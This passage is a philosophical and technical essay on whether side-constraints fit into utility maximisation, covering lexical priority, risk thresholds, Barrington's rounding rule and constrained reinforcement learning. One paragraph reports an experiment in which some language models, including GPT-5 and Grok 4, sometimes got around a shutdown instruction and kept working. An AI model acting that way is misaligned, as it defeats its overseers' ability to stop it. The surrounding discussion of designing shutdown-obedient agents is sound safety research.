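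If the aim is only to match a theory's verdicts, an even more direct method, named after Philippa Foot, ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This guarantees a match whenever the theory's judgements about which acts are better form a consistent ranking. The same method also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can "Kantianise" utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, though no one would conclude from this that utilitarians are Kantians.

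Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Others think the counterpart gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross, for instance, held that we should think a broken promise bad only because breaking promises is wrong. Portmore goes further than Dreier and argues that a consequentialism with agent-relative rankings accounts for constraints more plausibly than the usual side-constraint view does. On his account, a duty to respect people can explain why an agent ought to prefer the outcomes in which it does not use them as mere means. Who is right matters a good deal in ethics, but less to someone forecasting an agent's behaviour, who mainly needs to know which acts the agent will refuse.

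### What Brown's proof rules out

Brown tries to make consequentialising as easy as possible and then shows that it still has limits. He counts the whole possible world that an act would bring about as its outcome, and he sets aside uncertainty. He doesn't require that an act be right *because* its outcome is best, and he defines "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. Even on this definition, the claim that people ought to maximise the good is not a tautology, because there may be no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. Brown compares the claim to the old chemical theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, which was false because burning releases no such substance.

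He defines a moral theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the highest-ranked ones. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

- Agent neutrality: any two agents who face the same options may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
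- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice that includes both, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Side-constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose Ann violates someone's rights in one world and Ben does so in another. Each ought to choose the world in which the other commits the violation.

The obvious repair is to rank pairs of a world and an agent, so that the same world can rank high for Ann and low for Ben. Brown proves that no such ranking is ever the only one that fits a theory's verdicts. Ann's choices depend only on how the worlds rank for Ann, so all her pairs can move up or down relative to Ben's without changing any verdict. He concludes that agent-relative theories are coherent but give each of us something different to maximise. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single good for everybody, but not much of one for the exhaustiveness thesis,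 because decision theorists never expected two agents to share a utility function. Brown also admits that he lets every agent face every set of worlds, even worlds the agent could never bring about, and that agent neutrality might have no force without this assumption.

The other two conditions matter even for an agent on its own. If everything a builder could do, including giving up, would destroy a home, then an absolute ban on destroying homes makes every option wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so it can't make them all wrong. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Another proposal is to let the ranking run in a circle, so that each option ranks below some other, but then no assignment of numbers can represent it.

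Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a form of utilitarianism that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If the options are instead worth 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off falls to 80, so both 100 and 80 are permissible. No fixed ranking can put 80 below 100 in the first case and equal to it in the second. A ban on needless harm may have the same problem, since whether a harm is needless depends on what else the agent could have done.

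### How much a consequence contains

The economist Amartya Sen thought that people often care about the act of choosing as well as its result. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but who takes a less comfortable one when she chooses for herself. Sen called the result alone a culmination outcome, and the result together with how it came about a comprehensive outcome. The guest looks inconsistent if one records only where she sits, but her behaviour makes sense if one also records who chose the seat.

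Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, shows that the outcome may need to include even more. In one example, you are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave, but not whether to slam the door. You want to slam it if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and to leave quietly otherwise. You leave in either case, so she never gets the chance to shout, and a complete record of what you both did would omit what your choice depends on. Perea therefore enlarges the set of consequences to include what Barbara would have done. He also gives examples where the consequences need less detail, such as a chess player who treats all wins as the same consequence, however they come about.

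How much one includes in an outcome greatly affects what one can prove. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility from the idea that only consequences matter. He used decision trees, which are diagrams that show an agent's choices and the chance events between them in order. He held that an agent's behaviour should lead to the same consequences in any two trees that offer the same consequences. He also assumed that what an agent does at any point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead.

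The independence axiom follows quickly. Suppose an agent would pick X over Y, and that a coin toss now comes first, with heads leading to that choice and tails leading to Z. If the coin lands heads, only X and Y lie ahead, so the agent still picks X. Now suppose the agent must instead choose before the toss between "X on heads, Z on tails" and "Y on heads, Z on tails". The possible consequences and their probabilities are the same as before, so the agent must pick the gamble with X. Comparing a choice from three options at once with a choice from them in stages similarly shows that the agent's ranking must be complete and transitive. Perea reports that, with continuity added, behaviour must follow a utility function over consequences. Hammond later acknowledged that his treatment of zero-probability events was unsatisfactory. His repair, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities,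 and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, leads to a version of expected utility in which some considerations only break ties left by others.

The assumption that only what lies ahead in the decision tree matters is strong. EJT proposed that agents with preferential gaps refuse any option worse than one they have already turned down. The assumption forbids this policy, because the policy makes an agent's choice depend on a part of the tree it has already passed. The Barbara case also violates the assumption.

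Hammond holds that consequences should contain everything the decision-maker could possibly care about, so one could write past refusals, or the agent's own acts of harm, into the consequences. But this weakens the derivation. If a consequence includes whether the agent chose before or after the toss, the two trees above no longer offer the same consequences, so the agent need not choose alike in both. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) again allows an unrestricted range of finite decision trees. This too fits badly with consequences that include their own past, because "the builder chose to spare the homes" can't be the end of a tree in which the builder never had a choice.

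An agent can care only about consequences and still have no utility function over them, even once the consequences are specified. Perea compares two conditions. Under the weaker one, an agent's ranking of two strategies depends only on how likely each strategy makes each consequence. Under the stronger one, the agent ranks strategies by the expected value of a utility function over consequences. Game theorists assume the stronger condition whenever they write payoffs at the ends of a game tree.

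His counterexample is a game with three players who do not see everything the others have done. The probabilities that any two of the first player's strategies give to each ending are enough to work out everything that player believes about the other two players. The weaker condition therefore never compares two different beliefs, so it rules out almost nothing. It even allows the player to seem indifferent between endings 7 and 2, and between endings 2 and 8, while preferring ending 7 to ending 1 and ending 1 to ending 8, although no assignment of utilities to the endings fits that pattern.

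The missing requirement is that strengths of preference add up, so that the player's strength of preference for x over y, plus its strength of preference for y over z, equals its strength of preference for x over z. The difference between the two conditions is narrow, since Perea proves that they coincide in several common kinds of game, including those in which everyone sees all past moves, provided the player already has some expected-utility representation and no strategy weakly dominates another.

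### If any behaviour maximises something

If outcomes can be whole histories, the claim that agents maximise utility may lose all its content. Byrnes takes this point from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that an agent with preferences over histories could behave in any way at all. We can build a utility function for any agent by listing what it would do in every situation it could meet, and giving each history a score of minus one for every time the agent departs from the list. Whatever the agent does then earns the best score available. This works for a chess champion and for a robot that only wiggles its arm.

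Brown's limits are consistent with this. His ranking has to give the right verdict on every possible set of worlds, and the same two worlds appear together in many sets, alongside different alternatives. The function for the robot only has to fit one agent in one environment, where no complete history appears again alongside a new alternative.

One way to restore some content is to limit what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend only on flavour, for instance, we can predict that a competent agent will stop paying to trade ice creams in a circle. Computer scientists use a less severe limit in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A Markov reward assigns each step a number based only on the current state and the action taken, and the program maximises the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. This can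 express a simple ban on demolishing homes, because the penalty applies at the step when the program demolishes a home, whether or not any trace of the home survives.

But a Markov reward can't express every task. Suppose a driver alternates between two towns and may keep left in both or keep right in both, but may not switch. If both permitted policies earn the most possible reward, then keeping left and keeping right must earn the same in each town, since otherwise the driver could earn more by switching sides in one of them. But then a driver who switches earns just as much as one who doesn't. David Abel and colleagues used cases like this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Adding the side the driver kept to in the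 last town to the state fixes this problem, but every such addition brings the reward closer to an unrestricted function over histories.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later found similar limits for tasks that combine several objectives, attitudes to risk, and tasks that depend on what an agent is able to do. The rule "always be able to return to the start" is an example of the last kind. Whether an agent can return from a room depends on the doors elsewhere in the building, so a list of rewards for rooms that works in one building will fail in another. This is similar to the off-switch objection, since both requirements concern things that could happen but may never happen.

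Another way to give content to the claim that an agent maximises a utility function is to require the function to be simple. The arm-wiggling robot's function is only its list of behaviour with a minus sign in front, so it predicts nothing beyond the list. By contrast, "road value minus 1,000 for each home the builder demolishes" is much shorter than a list of the builder's choices, and it predicts what the builder will do in towns where nobody has observed it. Byrnes makes a similar point about time. If an agent acts on settled preferences about the world in ten years, an observer can guess that it will gather resources even without knowing what it wants. The observer can guess very little about an agent that acts on preferences about the next five seconds and gets new ones every five seconds, although that agent is also always maximising something. The robot's function clearly isn't simple,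 but other cases will be borderline because simplicity depends on the language used to describe things.

### What "exhaustive" can mean

If a utility function may assign any numbers to complete histories, then practically every agent has an exhaustive one, including an agent bound by side-constraints, so this fact is no argument against constraints. If the function must be over final world states, the exhaustiveness thesis is substantive, but it is false of any agent that refuses to do a harm that would leave no trace in the final state. Nothing in the axioms makes that refusal irrational.

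The thesis would be more useful if we specified in advance which features of a history the function may depend on, kept the function fixed over time, and tested it on choices we hadn't used to fit it. It would then be a claim about particular agents that evidence could refute. The function could still reflect constraints, because "homes that this builder demolishes" can be one of the features. A rule about what the agent could have done instead, or about what would happen if someone pressed a switch, needs a longer list of features, and the list may eventually grow so long that the function explains nothing.

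One can then also test the size of the numbers. A builder that subtracts 1,000 points for each home it demolishes will still demolish one to build a road worth 1,001 points more, but a builder with an absolute ban on demolishing homes will not.

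## Ways to build a constraint into a decision rule, and what each does with risk

A decision rule can limit harm through a penalty of 1,000 points per home, an absolute ban on demolition, or other means. The builder's three routes show how four common rules differ. For any option a, let V(a) be the expected value of the project and H(a) the expected number of homes the builder itself destroys.

### Four rules for the builder

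A filter removes the forbidden options and maximises over the rest:

maximise V(a) among the options with H(a) = 0

Only route C survives the filter, so the builder takes it.

Lexical priority settles one consideration first and uses the other only to break ties:

a is better than b if H(a) < H(b), or if H(a) = H(b) and V(a) > V(b)

Lexical priority also picks route C, because no homes is fewer than five or ten. But if route C is closed and the builder has to build something, the filter rules out every remaining route, while lexical priority picks route B.

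A finite penalty charges a fixed price, k, for each home:

maximise V(a) − k × H(a)

Routes A, B and C now score 100 − 10k, 96 − 5k and 92. The builder takes route A if k is below 0.8 and route C if k is above 0.8. At k = 0.8, all three score 92.

A budget sets a ceiling, b, on the expected harm:

maximise V(a) among the options with H(a) ≤ b

With a budget of five homes, the builder takes route B. Engineers use this rule in constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, where the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In the constrained version, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of something else, such as harm, under a limit.

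### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a budget is the extra value the agent could get if the budget were one unit larger. If the budget rises from no homes to five, the builder can move from route C to route B and gain four points, or 0.8 points per home. Raising the budget from five homes to ten gains another four points, so the shadow price stays at 0.8.

With a penalty equal to the shadow price, the builder is indifferent between routes A, B and C, so the penalty doesn't ensure that it stops at five homes. If route B were worth 98, any penalty between 0.4 and 1.2 would make it the best route. If it were worth only 94, no penalty would make it the best, because the builder would switch straight from A to C as the penalty rose.

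A budget on expected harm still allows gambles whose actual harm could exceed it. A builder that tosses a fair coin between routes A and C destroys five homes on average and builds a road worth 96 on average. The toss meets the budget and is exactly as good as route B by the builder's standards. If route B were worth 94, the toss would be better, although ten families would lose their homes half the time. To rule out the toss, the budget would have to limit the number of homes the builder might destroy, not just the average.

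Budgets and penalties also have different effects when the options change. Suppose the town grows and every route doubles in value, to 200, 192 and 184. A builder with a budget of five homes still takes route B, and the shadow price rises to 1.6. A builder with a penalty of 1 switches from route C to route A, which now scores 190 against 187 for B and 184 for C. So a penalty is a poor way to guarantee that harm stays below some level, unless we know in advance how much the agent could gain by causing it.

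A budget has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't prevent needless harm that falls within its limit. If route B were worth only a hundredth of a point more than route C, a builder with five homes left in its budget would still destroy all five, which is needless harm on the tolerant reading.

### Utility as an ordered list

A builder with lexical priorities doesn't have a utility function of the usual kind, because its preferences violate continuity. Suppose it can build a road worth 100 or a road worth 92, neither of which destroys any homes, or it can destroy a home, and it prefers these options in that order. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and the last to be exactly as good as the second. But the builder first compares the expected number of homes destroyed, so it prefers the road worth 92 to any gamble with a chance of destroying a home, however small.

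The other three axioms hold. The builder can compare any two options (completeness), and its ranking has no cycles (transitivity). Independence holds because mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third changes their expected harms in the same way, and likewise their expected values, so the option that ranked higher still does.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that this pattern is general. If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, expected utility can still represent them, but each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent takes the expected value of each entry and compares the resulting lists by their first entries, then by the next if those are equal, and so on.

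So lexical priority gives up only one axiom, the one that Gustafsson found hardest to defend and that Lazar thinks deontologists could plausibly reject. Such an agent still loosely fits the exhaustiveness thesis, because everything it cares about is on the list. But the entries don't trade off against one another, and people usually have such trade-offs in mind when they say a rational agent must have a single utility function.

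Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply such a list to the problem of getting an AI system to shut down on command. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some values are infinitely larger than others.) They want a system that never blocks a shutdown its user has asked for, never causes one the user hasn't asked for, and otherwise does its tasks well. They also assume that its preferences about tasks and about shutdown are independent of each other. They prove that its utility must then be a sum of two parts:

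utility = γ × (1 if the system obeys, 0 if not) + value of the task

The bonus for obeying, γ, has to be larger than anything the system could gain on the task by disobeying. If it could gain up to 10 points on each task, the bonus would have to be above 10 for one task and above 30 for three, so no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient option then scores infinity, whether the work is good or bad. Ranking options by obedience first and task value second solves both problems.

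The paper cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were working through several tasks and learned that they would be shut down if they started the next one. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around the shutdown instruction and kept working. Benavoli and colleagues doubt that a system would reliably learn the right priorities from examples of people's preferences. If the examples don't record whether the user had asked for a shutdown, the system will learn to favour whichever choice was more common in them. They suggest building in the priority of obedience and letting the system learn only the task values.

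This result is theoretical, and the paper leaves implementation to future work. "Requires" in the title is a little strong, because if the combined value of all the tasks has a limit, a finite bonus above that limit gives the same choices as the list whenever outcomes are certain.

Benavoli and colleagues admit that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list of priorities might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because every car journey has some chance of killing someone. They think a shutdown command is an easier case because it is clear and engineers can prepare for what follows, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

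### When every risk counts

The robot's problem affects lexical priority in general. Suppose one road is worth 92 and has a one-in-a-million chance of toppling a crane onto a house. Another is worth 20 and has a one-in-1.1-million chance of doing so. The lexical builder takes the second road. Value makes a difference only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens.

In the thesis *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's description of such agents, who must stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move". An infinite penalty for killing is even worse, because any act with some chance of incurring it has an expected value of minus infinity. Driving to the shops carries some chance of killing someone, so the agent would rank it equal to committing murder.

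In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that anyone who gives one consideration absolute priority has three options, all bad.

One way to build in a constraint is to forbid any act that has some chance of violating it. A constraint against breaking promises would then forbid everything you could do, because for any act there is some small chance that you once promised not to do it and have forgotten.

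Another is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule. Then the rule hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining option forbids acts whose chance of breaking the rule is above some threshold, and lets good consequences justify the others. This is the most natural choice, but it creates problems when someone takes several risks.

Huemer raises two objections to using the doctrine of double effect to rescue the strictest option. On an absolute version of the doctrine, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but it can be permissible to harm them as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target can't be sure that no civilians will die, but he can be sure that he doesn't mean to kill any, so perhaps he can obey the rule with certainty. Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions, though he grants that the rule could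 be limited to conscious ones. His more serious objection is that one can intentionally harm a person without being sure that the person is innocent. The doctrine doesn't specify how likely it must be that the person is innocent before the ban applies, so the same three options arise again.

### Risks that add up

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, you may shoot him in their defence, but if he isn't, you would be killing an innocent man.

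Suppose you may shoot the skier only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. You put it at 4%, so you may shoot. Now suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group of ten. If their intentions are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. So you may not shoot both, even though each shot is allowed on its own.

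Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is fine whether or not you do the other, then it is fine to do both. He gives the example of criminal trials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone you know is innocent. If a court convicts only when it is 99% sure, each conviction may be acceptable, but anyone who sets up such a court knows that after a thousand convictions it will have punished about ten innocent people.

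Goals with absolute priority lead to a similar problem. Suppose that producing a great work of art matters more than any amount of ordinary welfare, but only when the chance of success is above a threshold. You have $20,000, and two artists will each give up unless they get $10,000. If each artist's chance of success is just below the threshold, you shouldn't support either of them. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above it, so you should support both.

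A defender of thresholds can say that whether a shot is permissible depends on what else you do. Perhaps you may shoot the second skier only if you haven't already shot the first. This removes the contradiction, but it means that ten people may die because the skier endangering them came second. It also leaves open which risks should be added together. If each car journey has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, a delivery firm that makes a million journeys has about a 63% chance of causing at least one death. A threshold on the firm's total risk would close it down, however careful its drivers were, while a threshold on each journey would allow any total risk as long as no single journey exceeded the threshold.

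Some philosophers apply the threshold to possible circumstances instead of acts, and treat any circumstance whose probability is below it as impossible. In his thesis, Barrington applies this idea to two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have identical missiles to test. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians in it or one with 101. If the threshold is 0.3%, Boris can't ignore the danger and isn't permitted to fire. Doris is permitted to fire, because she faces two dangers of 0.2% each and can ignore both.

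Lazar makes the same complaint about a firefighter who ignores unlikely changes in the weather, since she can divide "the wind changes" into as many sub-cases as she likes. A threshold on the total chance that an act will kill civilians avoids this problem, and treats Boris and Doris alike. But it ignores how many people would die, so a small chance of killing one person counts the same as an equal chance of killing a billion.

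### Barrington's rounding rule

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a rule that allows small risks and also takes account of how much harm is at stake. The agent first works out an act's expected deontic weight, D(a), which measures how well the act respects its duties. If each killing counts as −1, a 1% chance of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01. The agent then rounds this number to the nearest multiple of some unit n, which depends on the context. It picks the act with the best rounded weight and uses expected value, without rounding, to break ties:

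compare round(D(a)) first, then V(a)

Suppose n is 0.05, so that any expected weight between −0.025 and 0 rounds to zero. A 1% chance of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. But a 1% chance of killing a hundred people has an expected weight of −1, and no benefit can justify it if there is a safe alternative. Deaths also count in V(a), so the agent still prefers the smaller of two risks that round to zero, other things being equal.

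The rule also gives better answers when every option is dangerous. Suppose two acts each have about a 30% chance of killing someone, and the very slightly riskier one would also cure a billion headaches. Strict lexical priority favours the safer act. Under Barrington's rule, the two risks usually round to the same number, so the rule favours the act that cures the headaches. If the extra risk crosses a rounding boundary, the rule favours the safer act instead. Barrington accepts this exception because if benefits could always justify a little more risk, the agent would just be maximising expected value.

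His rule violates the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom. The principle says that if you ought to do something given that an event happens, and also given that it doesn't, then you ought to do it. Barrington shows the violation with the example of Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver, with exactly one chamber loaded, at a woman called Amber.

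| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | He kills Amber | He frightens Amber |
| Ronnie doesn't pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Suppose "many" is a thousand, each death has a value of −1, and the fright has a value of −0.001. The expected deontic weight of pulling the trigger is −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the choice depends on expected value. The expected value of pulling is about −0.011 and that of not pulling is −10, so Ronnie ought to pull the trigger.

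But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, pulling the trigger would be certain to kill Amber, and his duty would forbid it. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten her. So he ought not to pull the trigger, whichever chamber is loaded, yet he ought to pull it when he doesn't know which one is.

Barrington thinks this has a good explanation. If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, the duty would apply, and if Ronnie knew that it wasn't, there would be no benefit. When Ronnie is uncertain, the risk is too small for the duty to apply, but there is still a chance of saving many people. Barrington adds that, on plausible assumptions, an absolutist must give up either the sure-thing principle or transitivity.

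His explanation is less convincing for Ronnie than it would be for a driver. A driver gets to the shops even on journeys when nobody dies. Ronnie can save people only if he kills Amber, and he thinks that no number of lives could justify killing her. If he is right, it is hard to see how those same lives could justify a 1% chance of killing her.

An absolutist could fix this by ignoring any benefit that arises only when the act violates the duty. Ronnie would then leave the trigger alone, but the rule would still break the sure-thing principle. Suppose he has a machine with a hundred equally likely settings. Setting 1 kills Amber and saves nobody, setting 2 saves a thousand people and harms nobody, and the other 98 only frighten her. If he learns that the setting is 1 or 2, the chance of killing Amber is 50%, and he must leave the machine off. If he learns that it is one of the other 98,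 he has no reason to turn it on. If he learns nothing, the risk is only 1%, and he ought to turn it on.

Barrington's explanation works much better here, since Ronnie is taking a small risk for a benefit that doesn't depend on killing anyone. But it is still strange that Ronnie would be better off refusing an offer to tell him whether the setting was 1 or 2, because either answer would make him leave the machine off and lose the chance to save a thousand people. A conscientious person who might be about to kill someone would normally want to know more.

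Small risks can also add up under this rule. If a hundred people each have a revolver like Ronnie's pointed at them, the risk from each shot rounds to zero, but the chance that somebody dies is about 63%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely when the agent has already taken some risks. The rule would then depend on the agent's past risks, which raises the delivery firm's problem of where to start counting.

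### Other ways to handle risk

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks deontologists are wrong to multiply the wrongness of killing by a probability. If you can't know whether a shot will kill an innocent person, you are choosing whether to take that risk, not whether to kill or spare someone, and different principles may apply to taking risks. Lazar groups him with philosophers who would base moral choice on what the agent simply believes, as a jury convicts when it believes beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty.

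This seems closer to how people think about duties, and it explains why driving doesn't count as a fraction of a murder, even though it carries a small risk of killing someone. But it doesn't obviously help with risks that add up. A judge can believe each of a thousand defendants guilty when considering them individually, and still believe that some of the thousand are innocent. We would still need a principle for how many such risks a court may take.

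Lazar prefers to keep multiplying utilities by probabilities and to change the utilities. He argues that reasons should count in proportion to their probability, and that anyone who wants to treat large risks differently should explain what makes them morally different. He suggests that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the killer thought the victim was to be innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows the victim less respect.

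Suppose, for illustration, that a killing counts as −10 if the agent thought it only 1% likely, and as −1,000 if the agent was certain of it. The expected penalties are then 0.1 and 1,000, so the rule penalises small risks lightly and near-certain killing very heavily, without any threshold in between. But because the penalties are finite, the ban is never absolute. The agent can also still reduce its total penalty by dividing up a risk. A hundred separate 1% risks carry a total expected penalty of 10, compared with 1,000 for one certain killing, although on average they also kill one person.

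Lazar also thinks we can't avoid all this by calling the two considerations incomparable. He imagines that you can save a national park by setting off a bomb that will kill an innocent person. If the park and the life are incomparable, he argues, the park must also be incomparable with a 1% chance of the death. Otherwise we could raise the chance step by step until the two were about equal, and then work out how the park compares with the life itself. Since almost every act has some tiny chance of killing someone, almost all our options would be incomparable, and we would be paralysed. But the argument assumes that the two are about equal at some point. An agent with preferential gaps might prefer saving the park when the chance of a death is tiny, prefer not to when it is high, and have no preference over a wide range in between.

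Another approach is to cap the total value of all other goods. Barrington's thesis mentions that Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have proposed a model in which lesser goods can never add up to more than a duty. Imagine a builder whose projects can never be worth more than 100 points in total, however many it completes, and which loses 1,000 points for each home it destroys. It will never knowingly destroy a home. It will take a one-in-10,000 risk of destroying one if it gains more than 0.1 points, but it will never take a risk above 10%. Because the cap covers all its projects together, it will never adopt a plan that would destroy more than a tenth of a home on average, so long as it can always choose to do nothing.

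This builder satisfies all four axioms and the sure-thing principle, and the problem of adding up risks doesn't arise. With the same numbers, Ronnie would leave the trigger alone, because a 1% chance of killing Amber lowers expected utility by 10 points, while a 1% chance of saving any number of people raises it by at most 1. So an ordinary utility function can come very close to an absolute constraint. The drawback is that extra goods count for less and less as the total approaches the ceiling, so a rescuer who had already saved thousands of people would hardly care about saving ten more.

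### Training and testing agents with constraints

Barrington thinks AI systems with absolute constraints would be safer than systems that just maximise expected value. If a system concludes that killing millions of people would maximise value, it could be right, but it is far more likely to have the wrong goals. A ban on mass killing would therefore improve its behaviour even if we didn't know what its goals were.

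Barrington suggests two ways to train such a system. The first is to punish it for taking an unacceptable risk, even when the outcome is good. If a program prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it when the patient recovers and punishes it when the patient dies. Barrington would punish it in both cases. The second is to train two parts separately. One proposes the action with the highest expected reward, and the other vetoes proposals that are too risky. He also argues that such constraints would survive further training. He reports no experiments of his own, but notes that Hendrycks and colleagues had used a similar design with some success in limited settings.

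In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) tested a rule that combines a filter with a probability threshold. They give the agent a reward for its task and a separate norm, such as "with a probability of at least 85%, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". The agent starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. It then goes through the states one by one, looking for a better action among those that keep the probability high enough. They prove that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no single permitted change can improve it.

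Makarova and Abbas ran the method on two very small examples, one with four states and one with six. In the smaller one, the agent had to have at least a 40% chance of reaching a certain state. It found the best permitted policy, worth 71.05, after changing its action in two of the states. In the larger one, the agent was a robot on a grid, and its movements sometimes went wrong. With the 85% norm about hazards, the best permitted policy was worth 168.42 and had a 90% chance of success. The agent stopped at a worse policy because it would have had to change several actions at once to improve. When it was allowed to try permitted actions at random some of the time, it could find the best policy.

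In these tests, the agent sometimes got less reward under the norm partly because of how it searched, not just because of what the norm ruled out. The threshold applies to the whole run rather than to each step, so the robot can't get round it by dividing a large risk into many small steps. But the threshold resets with each run, and a robot with a 90% chance of success on each run would have about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

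Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five agents in 1,000 simulated rescues. The agents followed fixed planning rules and did not learn. Each 20-by-20 grid had five victims and five hazard zones, and each victim could be picked up only within 45 units of time. The user assigned the agent one victim to rescue. Entering a hazard zone violated a norm. The amoral agent went after only the assigned victim. The deontic agent did the same but avoided hazards. The utilitarian agent ignored the norm and made detours to pick up other victims when this raised its score. A mixed agent made such detours but avoided hazards, and a "dutiful" agent did so only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

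The researchers ran the scenarios twice. In one version, each step into a hazard took five extra units of time, and in the other it took no extra time. The table shows how often three of the agents completed the assigned rescue.

| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The three agents that followed the norm never entered a hazard. The deontic agent did better than the amoral one when hazards slowed agents down, because the norm kept it out of them, but the norm reduced its rescues by almost a fifth when hazards were harmless. A constraint can therefore help an agent when it rules out actions that would have been unwise anyway.

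The utilitarian agent entered hazards most often. Its score added 100 points for each person rescued and subtracted only one point per unit of hazard exposure, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent with a heavier penalty would have done.

The dutiful agent had one more constraint than the mixed agent, yet it rescued more people. When hazards caused no delay, it rescued 1.54 people per scenario on average, against 1.36 for the mixed agent, and completed the assigned rescue 81.1% of the time, against 50.7%. A perfect maximiser never does better by its own measure when it has fewer options, but the mixed agent judged each detour by its immediate effect on the score, and often made detours that lost it more later. The dutiful agent's extra constraint, to finish the assigned rescue first, made up for this lack of foresight. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues did not test what happens when an agent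 is unsure whether a square is hazardous, so their results don't help to choose between thresholds, rounding and penalties.

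## What makes a harm needless, and whether a rule against it is consistent

The builder with a ban on needless harm chose route C, assuming that eight points in a hundred were a small loss for the sake of ten homes. Whether the ban requires that choice depends on what "needless" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

- Strict: a harm is needless if another option would serve the agent's end at least as well and do less harm.
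- Tolerant: a harm is needless if another option would serve the end nearly as well and do less harm.
- Priced: a harm is needless if the agent gains too little by it to justify a harm of that size.

On the strict reading, none of the builder's three routes does needless harm. Route A destroys ten homes, but no other route is worth as much, so the builder may take it. The ban would matter only if a second version of route A, also worth 100, spared a few homes by putting the storage yard elsewhere.

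### Harm as a tie-breaker

A strict ban ranks options by how well they serve the end and uses harm to break ties:

x is better than y if V(x) > V(y), or if V(x) = V(y) and H(x) < H(y)

This reverses the order of the lexical rule from the previous section, putting the project first and the homes second. The ranking is complete and has no cycles. Following it never makes the agent achieve less of its goal, so even a builder that cared almost only about roads could adopt it.

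For the same reason, it protects people very little. Two options hardly ever serve an end exactly equally well, so a builder that estimates values to several decimal places will almost never have a tie to break, and the rule would still let it demolish a thousand homes for a gain of a hundredth of a point.

Judges faced this problem in *Ford v. Wiley*, an English animal cruelty case of 1889 in which a farmer had sawn off his cattle's horns. The Spectator reported a week later that sawing them off close to the head was excruciatingly painful, while cutting off only the tips was painless and enough to stop the cattle from goring each other dangerously. So the farmer's act failed even the strict test. But according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Ford v. Wiley*, a painful operation is justifiable only if it has a legitimate aim, no less painful method could reasonably achieve that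 aim, and the pain is proportionate to it. The third condition would rule out causing agony for a trivial benefit, even if there were no other way to get it.

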